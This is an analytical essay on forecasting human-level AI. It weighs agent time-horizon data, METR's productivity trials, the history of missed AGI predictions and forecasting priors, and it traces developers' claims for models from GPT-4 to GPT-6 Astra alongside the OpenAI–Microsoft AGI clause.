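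Naam draws a much less flattering conclusion from such data. He calculates that at 80% success, OpenAI's agents can handle real tasks of only about 16 minutes, even after he adjusts the figure upwards to allow for unclear or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools. For Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, he gets about nine minutes. Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR horizons are much longer, at roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times his figure) and six hours for Google (41 times).

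It may seem odd that agents succeed at nearly half of all three-hour tasks but are only 80% reliable at 16 minutes. Both can be true if success falls slowly as tasks get longer. Take this curve, with t in hours:

s(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/2.5)^0.62)

The curve gives 80% at 16 minutes, about 47% at three hours and about 37% at six, which is close to Naam's figure and OpenAI's. It is an illustration, with constants picked to pass near those figures. Neither OpenAI nor Naam has published it as a fit, and it mixes Naam's adjusted figure with OpenAI's unadjusted ones.

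The exponent of 0.62 makes the curve flat. The 50% horizon is two and a half hours, more than nine times the 80% horizon. With an exponent of 1, it would be four times the 80% horizon. We would expect a flat curve when the type of work matters as much as its length. For example, an agent may monitor a training run for hours without trouble but fail at half an hour's work on the serving code.

On a flat curve, small errors in the success rate also produce large errors in the horizon. If the agents' true success rate on 16-minute tasks were 85% instead of 80%, and the curve kept its shape, the 80% horizon would be about 28 minutes. Naam's figure of 16 minutes is therefore rough, as is any ratio calculated from it.

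Some of the 33-fold gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. Naam notes that someone who knows the field well can be much faster than the newcomers METR uses for comparison, by one estimate up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume people ten times as fast, the remaining gap is only about threefold for OpenAI and fourfold for Google. The messiness of real work could easily account for that.

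Naam's stronger claim is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. If that continued, it would be evidence that benchmark gains are no longer turning into useful work at the same rate. But four months is a short period, OpenAI changed its method between its two reports, and the mix of tasks may have shifted. Over the full seven months to October, success on longer tasks rose too much to suggest a stall.

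Naam calls the systems impressive. He mainly disputes the forecast that AI will soon do tasks that take people years, and OpenAI's data support him well on that point. If the illustrative curve held for longer tasks, agents would complete only about 15% of real tasks that take a person a 40-hour week.

### Developer productivity outside the laboratories

Time horizons don't measure how much AI speeds up people's work. In METR's trial of early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a wide margin of error, from 2% to 39% longer. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers chose their own tasks and submitted descriptions in advance, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one.

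Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. AI now cut their time per task by an estimated 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect. The change among the returning developers, from 19% slower to 18% faster, is large, but it comes from only ten people.

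METR thinks these estimates are probably too low, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing from the study. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20.

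Holding back tasks like these can greatly change the result. Suppose a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI cuts the time by 10% on half of them and by 90% on the other half. The true saving is 50%, but if the developer never submits the tasks where AI saves the most time, the measured saving is 10%.

Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, probably put off more people. Some participants ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken, and one finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI. METR considers the trial very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up, though it believes developers were gaining more from AI by early 2026 than a year before. It is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, and trials that assign each person, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. Assigning people would stop them from holding back particular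 tasks but make it even harder to recruit anyone who relies on AI.

Measuring finished software avoids the problem of timing people. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads can understate what the models can do, though, because people don't need more software just because programmers can write it faster.

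## Dated predictions of human-level AI and what the missed ones prove

Researchers have predicted human-level AI since the 1950s, and every prediction whose date has passed has been wrong, at least on a demanding definition of the term. Sceptics cite this as a reason to doubt today's developers. Most retellings oversimplify the history. Some of the famous predictions were about something narrower than human-level AI, and one may have been invented.

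### Simon, Minsky and the first deadlines

*Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) contains the best-known early predictions, which Herbert Simon had delivered in a banquet speech in November 1957. Within ten years, he said, a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. AGIRecord, a website that tracks AI predictions, points out that the chess prediction came true almost 30 years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

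None of the four was about human-level AI. Simon also predicted that machines would handle as wide a range of problems as people do, but he dated this only to "a visible future" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957*, 2020). Chess seemed relevant because some early researchers believed that a great chess program would have captured the core of human thought, according to a history cited by Muehlhauser (2016). Deep Blue could only play chess, so that belief was also wrong.

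Simon also wrote that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Writers usually cite his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, but Muehlhauser dates the passage to 1960. In it, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in rough physical environments, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. He may therefore have meant something less than AGI, but even that did not happen within twenty years.

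Other predictions were clearly about general intelligence. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. In 1962 I. J. Good guessed that machines would begin to improve themselves explosively in 1978.

The most extreme prediction may not be genuine. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in Life magazine, quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who helped build the robot, said many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also misspells the robot's name and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". But the evidence that Minsky was more cautious in 1970 is mostly his own recollection, and the earliest source Muehlhauser found for it dates from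 1981. The 1967 statement is better evidence of Minsky's optimism because he published it himself.

A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists found that about 27% expected human-level systems within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. The last group could still be right, because their dates all fall after 2022. The researchers whose predictions became famous were more optimistic than many of their colleagues, so a history based on their predictions exaggerates how wrong the field was.

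### The Lighthill report and the quiet years

Britain's Science Research Council soon commissioned a report on AI from the mathematician James Lighthill because it was concerned that British research was not producing the promised results, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). Lighthill, who did not work in the field, spent two months reading and corresponding with researchers.

Lighthill's survey in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains an early version of the "always around the corner" argument. In 1972, respected scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might surpass people by 2000. Lighthill replied that it would be wise to compare past predictions with what had happened since.

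The combinatorial explosion also gave him a technical reason to expect more disappointment. If a program must choose among ten options at every step, there are a million possible six-step plans and a trillion twelve-step plans. A computer ten times as fast can search only one step further. His argument was stronger than a list of missed dates because it explained why the methods of 1972 would keep failing on larger problems.

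British funding fell sharply afterwards. By one account that Muehlhauser quotes, the government ended support for AI research at all but two universities. An overview published with the report describes a loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade. The cuts had causes besides missed predictions. Agar (2020) shows in *What is science for?* that the council steered the supposedly independent report at the outset, and that Lighthill had long believed the best research was closely tied to practical problems. In the United States, funding for machine translation had already ended after a critical review in 1966. Historians disagree about how bad the 1970s were. Nils Nilsson, who worked on the robot in Darrach's article, called the decade from about 1975 a boom.

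For nearly two decades after Lighthill, hardly anyone in the field promised AGI. Muehlhauser examined a collection of published forecasts and found only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992. The enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. Researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn colleagues against raising expectations too high. Optimism about AGI therefore came in two separate periods, one that ended in the early 1970s and another that began with futurists in the 1990s and later spread to the companies that build AI.

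### Musk, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis

Company leaders' recent predictions are easier to find but often harder to score. The table lists some of the clearest and their status as of early December 2026.

| Speaker | Date | Prediction | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI) | April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest person, probably in 2025 and within two years | Missed |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | September 2024 | Superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" | Open |
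| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | October 2024 | "Powerful AI" possible as early as 2026, but perhaps much later | Open |
| Dario Amodei | March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code within three to six months | Missed |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | March 2025 | Human-level AI in five to ten years | Open until 2030 to 2035 |
| Sam Altman | October 2025 | An automated "research intern" by September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |

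Musk effectively conceded his miss at Davos in January 2026, when he said AI smarter than any person might arrive by the end of that year and would come no later than 2027. Amodei's prediction about code missed its date but was less wrong about the direction, since Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026.

Altman's "few thousand days" is too vague to be much use, since two thousand days from his essay *The Intelligence Age* would be March 2030 and five thousand would be mid-2038. Amodei's "as early as 2026", from *Machines of Loving Grace*, can hardly be wrong, because he allowed for a much later date in the same sentence. By "powerful AI" he meant systems more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. Anthropic made a firmer prediction in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected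 such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. It should be possible to check that prediction within months.

### How past forecasters chose their dates

The study sceptics cite most often is *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), which analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and reported that the most common answer was 15 to 25 years away. It also reported that experts' predictions contradicted one another and looked just like those of non-experts and like earlier, failed predictions, which suggested that expertise added nothing.

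The comparison of experts with non-experts depended on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read a column headed "expert authority" as a list of experts, but it marked predictions that relied on expert opinion without further argument. As a result, several people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

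Armstrong then compared groups by occupation. The results below are from AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People who worked on AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. That could be because they knew more about it or because optimists choose to work on AGI, and these figures don't show which.

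Predictions about 20 years away are still common, which fits the suspicion that forecasters like dates close enough to be exciting but too distant to check soon. But the sample is too odd to establish this. In an edited version with 65 individual forecasts, Muehlhauser found that about 70% came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts adds that when predictions are spread over a century, most of them must be wrong, though together they could still be informative.

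Case studies of famous predictions provide evidence that does not depend on the misread column. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than experts' unaided judgement. It is therefore sensible to widen the range around a confident date in both directions.

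### Do the dates recede?

A simple ratio shows whether a forecaster keeps moving the date:

slip = change in predicted date / time elapsed

A slip of 0 means the date has stayed the same. A slip of 1 means the event is still as far off as before, and a negative slip means the date has moved earlier.

| Forecast | Period | Predicted date | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good, self-improving or "ultraintelligent" machine | 1962 to 1970 | 1978 → about 1994 | 2.0 |
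| Elon Musk, latest date given | April 2024 to January 2026 | April 2026 → end of 2027 | about 1 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027* | April to November 2025 | 2028 → about 2030 | about 3.4 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | August 2025 to July 2026 | 16 months later | 1.5 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | August 2025 to July 2026 | 3 months later | 0.3 |
| AI Impacts survey of AI researchers | 2022 to 2023 | 2060 → 2047 | about −10 |

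Forecasters have revised their dates differently. AI Impacts' surveys on when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people have produced earlier dates over time, and the median moved from 2047 to 2042 in a later survey. Musk has pushed his date back by almost exactly one year for each year that has passed. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028, and he was still giving that date in 2023.

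A forecast's slip over a short period is unreliable evidence that it will keep slipping. Kokotajlo's median slipped two years in seven months, but in April 2026 he and his colleagues moved their forecasts earlier again, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, after time horizons had grown faster than they expected. This looks much more like responding to evidence than continually pushing the date back.

The two results from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, look contradictory because the easier milestone slipped five times as far as the harder one. The wording may explain some of this. To count as "weakly general AI", the easier milestone, a single system has to meet every condition, including a conversation test modelled on the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that no longer runs. So forecasters have to guess when somebody will hold a suitable test as well as when a model could pass it.

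Definitions also explain much of the gap between forecasts. In July 2026 Metaculus predicted that a system meeting its stricter definition would arrive in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its panel that spring, reported a median of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions. The survey's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave an 80% chance.

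A forecaster can keep pushing back the date of AGI and still be honest. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year. An accurate forecaster would always put the median about 13 and a half years away, so the predicted date would slip by one year for every year that AGI failed to arrive. It is more informative when the predicted date moves earlier, because the forecaster must have seen enough progress to outweigh another year of waiting.

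### What a missed date says about the next one

Bayes' rule shows how much a prediction should change a listener's mind:

new odds that AGI is near = old odds × P(statement if AGI is near) / P(statement if AGI is far)

Someone who predicts every year that AGI is two years away would do so whether it was near or far, so the prediction doesn't change the odds that AGI is near. Their record is a good reason to ignore their next prediction, but not to think that AGI is further away than other evidence suggests.

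A missed date does count against the theory behind it, more so when the prediction was confident. Suppose a listener gives even odds to an optimist's theory and a rival one. If the optimist's theory gave AGI a 90% chance of arriving by a certain date and the rival gave it 5%, a miss should lower the listener's confidence in the optimist's theory from 50% to just under 10%. A miss counts far less against a theory that made a hedged prediction. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares two theories about nuclear escalation in Ukraine. One gives each new shipment of weapons a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear strike, and the other gives it no chance. If the two theories start at even odds, three shipments without a strike lower the first theory's probability only to 48.5%. By the same logic, Musk's miss should reduce confidence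 in his theory more than a miss by Amodei would if 2026 ended without powerful AI.

Premise 3 of the sceptical argument, that the present promise is no better founded than earlier ones, is therefore the one that needs evidence. Simon extrapolated from a few programs that worked on small problems. Current forecasters have a better basis, several years of trends in time horizons and test scores, though these trends mostly cover tasks whose results a program can check. If a developer gives a date without explaining the basis for it, listeners have no reason to treat it differently from Simon's.

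The fact that every past prediction has failed is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because every expired prediction of an event is wrong until the event happens. In 1996, a critic could have correctly said that people had spent 39 years predicting a computer chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat the world champion the following May.

### Seventy years without AGI

The years of failure still tell us something, and Laplace's rule of succession is the simplest way to estimate how much. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. If N years have passed without AGI, the chance that it arrives within the next m years is:

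m / (N + 1 + m)

N is 70 if we count from the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that launched the field. The rule then gives a 1/72 chance of success in the next year, or about 1.4%, and a 10/81 chance within the next ten years, or about 12%. After N failures, the median wait is N + 1 years, so each further year of failure moves the predicted date two years later. Good's slip of 2.0 matches this rule, though he probably didn't use it.

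Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, points out that Laplace's rule gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the very first year of research, which is absurd. He lets the user choose that first chance, 1/X, by comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies. With his preferred setting for how fast beliefs should change, the formula becomes:

m / (X + N − 1 + m)

Setting X to 2 gives Laplace's rule. Davidson favours first-year chances between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

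| Chance in the first year | Chance in the next year, after 70 failures | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% |

If the yearly chance of AGI starts at 1 in 300, seventy years of failure lower it only from 0.33% to 0.27%, so the low figures come mainly from the initial guess. Anyone who thought in 1956 that AGI would be hard should not be very surprised that it hasn't arrived, so Davidson concludes that past failure is weak evidence against AGI soon.

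The estimate also changes if a trial is a fixed increase in effort instead of a year. Suppose each doubling of the computation used in AI counts as one trial, and there have been 70 doublings since 1956. If computation keeps growing fourfold a year, there will be 20 more in the next decade. If the first trial had a 1 in 300 chance of success, the probability of AGI within ten years is 5.1%, about twice the figure for calendar years. If computation grows only 1.4-fold a year, the decade would have about five doublings and the probability falls to 1.3%. In this framework, slower growth in computation is a much better reason to expect AGI later than any number of missed predictions.

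Davidson's own calculations show a similar effect. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted researchers' work and 15% when he counted computation. After weighting these and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he arrived at 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

A reader of the explanatory post *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objected that no clear first trial exists, so giving it a probability means little. Davidson answered that the trials are only a convenient way of describing uncertainty about the total effort AGI will take. That seems right, but the probability of success on the first trial is still a matter of judgement, and the result depends heavily on it. He also deliberately left out evidence about how capable AI had become, so his 8% is a starting point from 2021 for someone who knows nothing about current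 models. The measured progress since then is a reason to raise it.

### The "coffeepocalypse" and the sceptics' best reply

Alexander, who also helped write *AI 2027*, criticised a cruder version of the sceptical argument on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In what he called the "coffeepocalypse" argument, someone had reasoned that because people once wrongly feared coffee, AI would be safe too. Alexander replied that a single false alarm proves nothing, since people also worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol. To use false alarms as evidence, a critic would have to show that they outnumber ignored warnings, which hardly anyone tries to do.

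He found the same fault in an argument from his own side. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The story shows that an expert can be wrong about what is impossible, but it is very weak evidence about whether human-level AI is possible.

The essay is about danger rather than dates, and it is less effective against arguments from the record of AGI predictions. In a comment that Astral Codex Ten later published, one reader argued that people who argue by analogy should at least use close analogies. Coffee is a distant analogy, but earlier predictions of human-level AI are about as close as an analogy can get, because they concern the same event and often come from people in the same profession with similar reasons for optimism. A critic who uses the full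 record also avoids picking a convenient example.

The record of missed predictions justifies discounting the confidence of people who predict AGI. It can't show that AGI is far away, because the record would look the same the day before AGI arrived. A sceptic needs direct evidence for that claim. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer takes this better approach when he asks readers to "observe the world around you". If AI is about to transform ordinary life, a critic can fairly ask what it has changed so far.

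### The record of predicted stalls

People who forecast a stall have also been wrong, and the same rules should apply to them. Lighthill wrote in 1972 that machine recognition of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach". He was right about the methods he had examined, but by the 1990s banks were using a different method, neural networks, to read handwritten cheques.

Marcus's 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" came out a year before GPT-4. If the wall meant an end to large gains, the prediction was wrong, since the best models have kept improving, and faster since 2024. Two of the essay's warnings have held up much better. Marcus warned that scaling laws were observations that might not last, and developers did come to depend on more than pretraining. He also warned that neural networks would remain unreliable where mistakes have serious consequences, and reliability is still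 a weakness. His call for symbolic methods is hard to judge, since both sides can cite models that write their own programs as evidence.

Marcus deserves credit for making a checkable prediction. In 2022 he offered Musk a $100,000 bet that no AI would do more than two of five tasks by the end of 2029, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Most announcements of a plateau have no deadline. Random Chaos' *Why 'all exponentials become sigmoids' is a weak argument against AI scaling* summarizes another of Alexander's essays, in which he accepts that every growth curve must flatten eventually but complains that critics rarely say when. One of his examples is a Wharton paper that fitted a levelling-off curve to METR's time horizons just before the next model came out.

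Some critics also rely on poor data. Luu checked the claims of Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. In one case, Zitron argued that Facebook was losing users based on an outside company's unusually low estimate, although Meta's own figures generally showed usage growing. This isn't evidence about whether AI capability will stall, but it is a reason to check critics' figures as carefully as developers'.

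Cautious experts have often underestimated gains on particular tests. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, for the following summer. They expected about 13%, and the score was 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts expected a system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. A system did so in July 2025. The institute wrote in 2026 that its median expert seemed to be substantially underestimating progress. These misses are some reason to think the panel's 2050 date for AGI is too late, though a forecaster can underestimate test scores and still be right about how long AI will take to master every office job.

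Missed stall forecasts, like missed AGI dates, are weak evidence about whether the event will happen. If AI has gone 14 years without a lasting slowdown, counting from the 2012 breakthrough in neural networks, Laplace's rule gives about a 6% chance that one begins in the next year and a 40% chance that one begins within ten. These figures are as crude as those for AGI, and a different starting year would change them a lot, but they show that a decade of premature warnings can't rule out a stall.

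Dated forecasts will provide a better test. Ord predicts a slowdown from 2027. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt writes that he thinks the *AI 2027* scenario is far off. He published his own predictions so that readers could hold him to them at Christmas 2027.

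## What was promised for each model generation

Of the five models in the table, developers tied only Grok 5 and GPT-6 Astra directly to the arrival of AGI, although sceptics often say that developers present every new model as one step away from it. OpenAI made large claims for GPT-4, o3 and GPT-5, but Altman also made clear around each launch that the company did not yet have AGI.

| Model | What the developer said | What outsiders found | Later description |
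|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Altman: "still flawed, still limited" | 50% time horizon of about 4 minutes (METR) | Altman, a year later: it "kind of sucks" |
| o3, shown in December 2024 | Altman: a new phase of AI, but not AGI | 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, though it failed some very easy tasks | The economist Tyler Cowen called it AGI in April 2025 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Altman: "generally intelligent", but "missing something quite important" | Time horizon about 1.5 times o3's (METR) | Altman admitted that OpenAI had mishandled the launch |
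| Grok 5, unreleased in mid-September 2026 | Musk: chance of AGI "10% and rising" | Nothing to test | Musk, September 2026: still the model that would be AGI |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Brockman: "Welcome to the AGI era" | 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness | Brockman: "this model, the last one, or the next one" |

Two months before GPT-4 came out, Altman said people were "begging to be disappointed" because they expected an actual AGI. Researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, made the boldest claim for the model after testing an early version. Their paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" argued that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early, incomplete AGI. They based this on its ability to solve new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

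Altman both raised and lowered expectations of AGI around the time of o3, so quoting only one of his statements could mislead. In early January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". Two weeks later he told his followers to cut their expectations a hundredfold, because the company was not about to release AGI, "nor have we built it".

Grok 5 fits the sceptics' description best. In August 2025 Musk wrote that it would be out by the end of the year and would be "crushingly good", according to IBTimes UK's *Grok 5 Leak Reveals an AI So Large*. In November he moved the release to the first quarter of 2026. In September 2026, when xAI had reached Grok 4.7, a user asked him how close Grok 4.8 would be to AGI. He replied that Grok 5 would be the one, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026), a Chinese news report. His original estimate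 was more hedged, giving Grok 5 a 10% chance of being AGI.

### The GPT-5 launch

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after Altman had set high expectations for it. In July he said on a podcast that the model had answered a question he couldn't, which made him feel "useless relative to the AI". On the eve of the launch he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon from Star Wars. At the launch he compared GPT-3 to a school pupil, GPT-4 to a university student and GPT-5 to an expert with a doctorate. He also told reporters that GPT-5 could not keep learning after its release, which he thought an AGI should be able to do.

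Many of the problems with GPT-5's launch had little to do with the model's ability. One chart in OpenAI's presentation had a taller bar for 52.8% than for 69.1%. GPT-5 relied on a router, a program that sends each question to a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The router failed for part of the first day, which Altman said made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". OpenAI also removed older models from ChatGPT without warning, including GPT-4o, whose friendlier manner many people liked. Gill reports in *OpenAI Fast-Tracks GPT-6 After Rocky GPT-5 Rollout* that users complained GPT-5 felt "colder" and that OpenAI adjusted the model's tone. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. Altman later conceded that the company had handled the switch badly, according to BitDegree's *Sam Altman Admits GPT-5 Rollout Failed, Pins Hopes on GPT-6*.

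Critics were also disappointed in the model itself. In *After Disastrous GPT-5, Sam Altman Pivots to Hyping Up GPT-6*, Tangermann called the launch "a bit of a dud" and thought GPT-5 felt like an iterative improvement, although Altman had promised a revolution. Marcus called it overdue, overhyped and underwhelming.

GPT-5 was a small improvement on o3, the model before it, but a very large one on GPT-4. METR's first estimate of GPT-5's time horizon was about 1.5 times its estimate for o3 and more than 25 times its estimate for GPT-4. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 69.1% for o3. GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but o1 had already made about two-thirds of that gain.

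OpenAI had released o3 less than four months before GPT-5, so even the small 1.5-fold increase between them amounts to a doubling about every six months, slightly faster than the long-run trend. GPT-5 fell short of what Altman had led people to expect, but its results were not evidence of a stall.

Many people hadn't used the intermediate models. A few days after the launch, Altman said the share of free users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7%. Those users got almost a year of progress at once, but some of the loudest complaints were about the model's personality.

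### How frequent releases hide steady progress

The gain people notice at a launch depends on the pace of progress and on how long they have waited:

visible gain = yearly pace × years since the last release

If a company's models improve by a steady 15 ECI points a year, users see a gain of 30 points per release when releases are two years apart, five points when they are four months apart, and 2.5 points when they are two months apart. Progress is equally fast in all three cases, but users who get a new model every two months will keep saying that it is barely better than the old one.

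A gain of 2.5 points is also smaller than the uncertainty about a single model. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a score of about 155, with a range from 152.5 to 163. A small gain at one launch is therefore equally poor evidence of a stall or of continued progress, because nobody could reliably tell a gain of 2.5 points from a gain of one. Comparing models released at least a year apart avoids most of this problem.

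Version numbers add to the confusion because companies choose them. OpenAI could have called o3 GPT-5, and the model it launched as GPT-5 in August 2025 would then have been a minor update. Astra got a new whole number, GPT-6, only about two months after OpenAI's last update to GPT-5.6, and its improvement looks small or large depending on the measure. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra needed about 40 minutes per task where Sol had needed 75, and its score on ARC-AGI-3 was eight times Sol's.

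### What OpenAI claimed for Astra

OpenAI came closer to declaring AGI with GPT-6 Astra than with any earlier model. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might one day look back on the release as the moment AGI arrived, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He said he personally thought "we're there", but NDTV notes that OpenAI's official documents did not declare AGI. When asked whether the company was making a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term.

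According to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, Brockman wrote three days later that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". The claim covers three models, so testing only one of them can't refute it.

Others at OpenAI were more cautious. On the same day, Pachocki called for "extreme caution" and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). He also wrote that AI could only simulate aspects of human behaviour. An OpenAI executive said the company was 80% of the way to AGI and expected to have an internal AGI system by the end of 2026, according to 钛媒体's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*. That prediction is hard to reconcile with Brockman's view that AGI had already arrived.

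Outside tests supported the claim that Astra was very capable. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found it about as capable as its main rival, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and cheaper per task, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. If broad benchmark scores make Astra AGI, they presumably make Fable 5.1 AGI too.

### A definition with money attached

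OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition is demanding, but it leaves open how to count kinds of work, how much better than people a system must be, and who decides whether it qualifies.

Those gaps mattered because, under the terms of a partnership that began in 2019, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to new OpenAI technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the two companies handled this condition. In December 2024 The Information reported that, under their 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

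Profit is a strange measure of intelligence. A model could outperform every lawyer and engineer but earn too little to pass the test if rivals sold equally good systems cheaply, and a much weaker model could pass if enough people paid for it. The two companies could, however, use the test to determine when the investors would have been repaid, which was what they most needed to know.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure for declaring AGI. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI, and that Microsoft's rights to models and products would now last until 2032, even if AGI came first. OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early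 declaration and Microsoft from a late one, which is a good reason to have an independent panel verify it.

In April 2026 the companies agreed that the payments would run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a cap. Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Brockman confirmed in September that AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract. TechTrenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that he welcomed the AGI era 129 days after the change. The timing doesn't show that the new contract prompted the claim, because Astra was much better than earlier models. But under the old terms, declaring AGI could have started a formal review with a lot of money at stake, and by September Brockman could make the claim without contractual consequences.

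### Levels and scores

Researchers have tried to measure AGI without reference to money. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, rates systems separately on how well they perform and how many kinds of task they can do. A general system is "emerging" if it at least equals an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. It is "competent" if it reaches the median skilled adult on most of them. There are three higher levels. The paper rated ChatGPT as emerging AGI. Because the scale has several levels of AGI, a company can truthfully claim AGI at a level far below what its listeners imagine.

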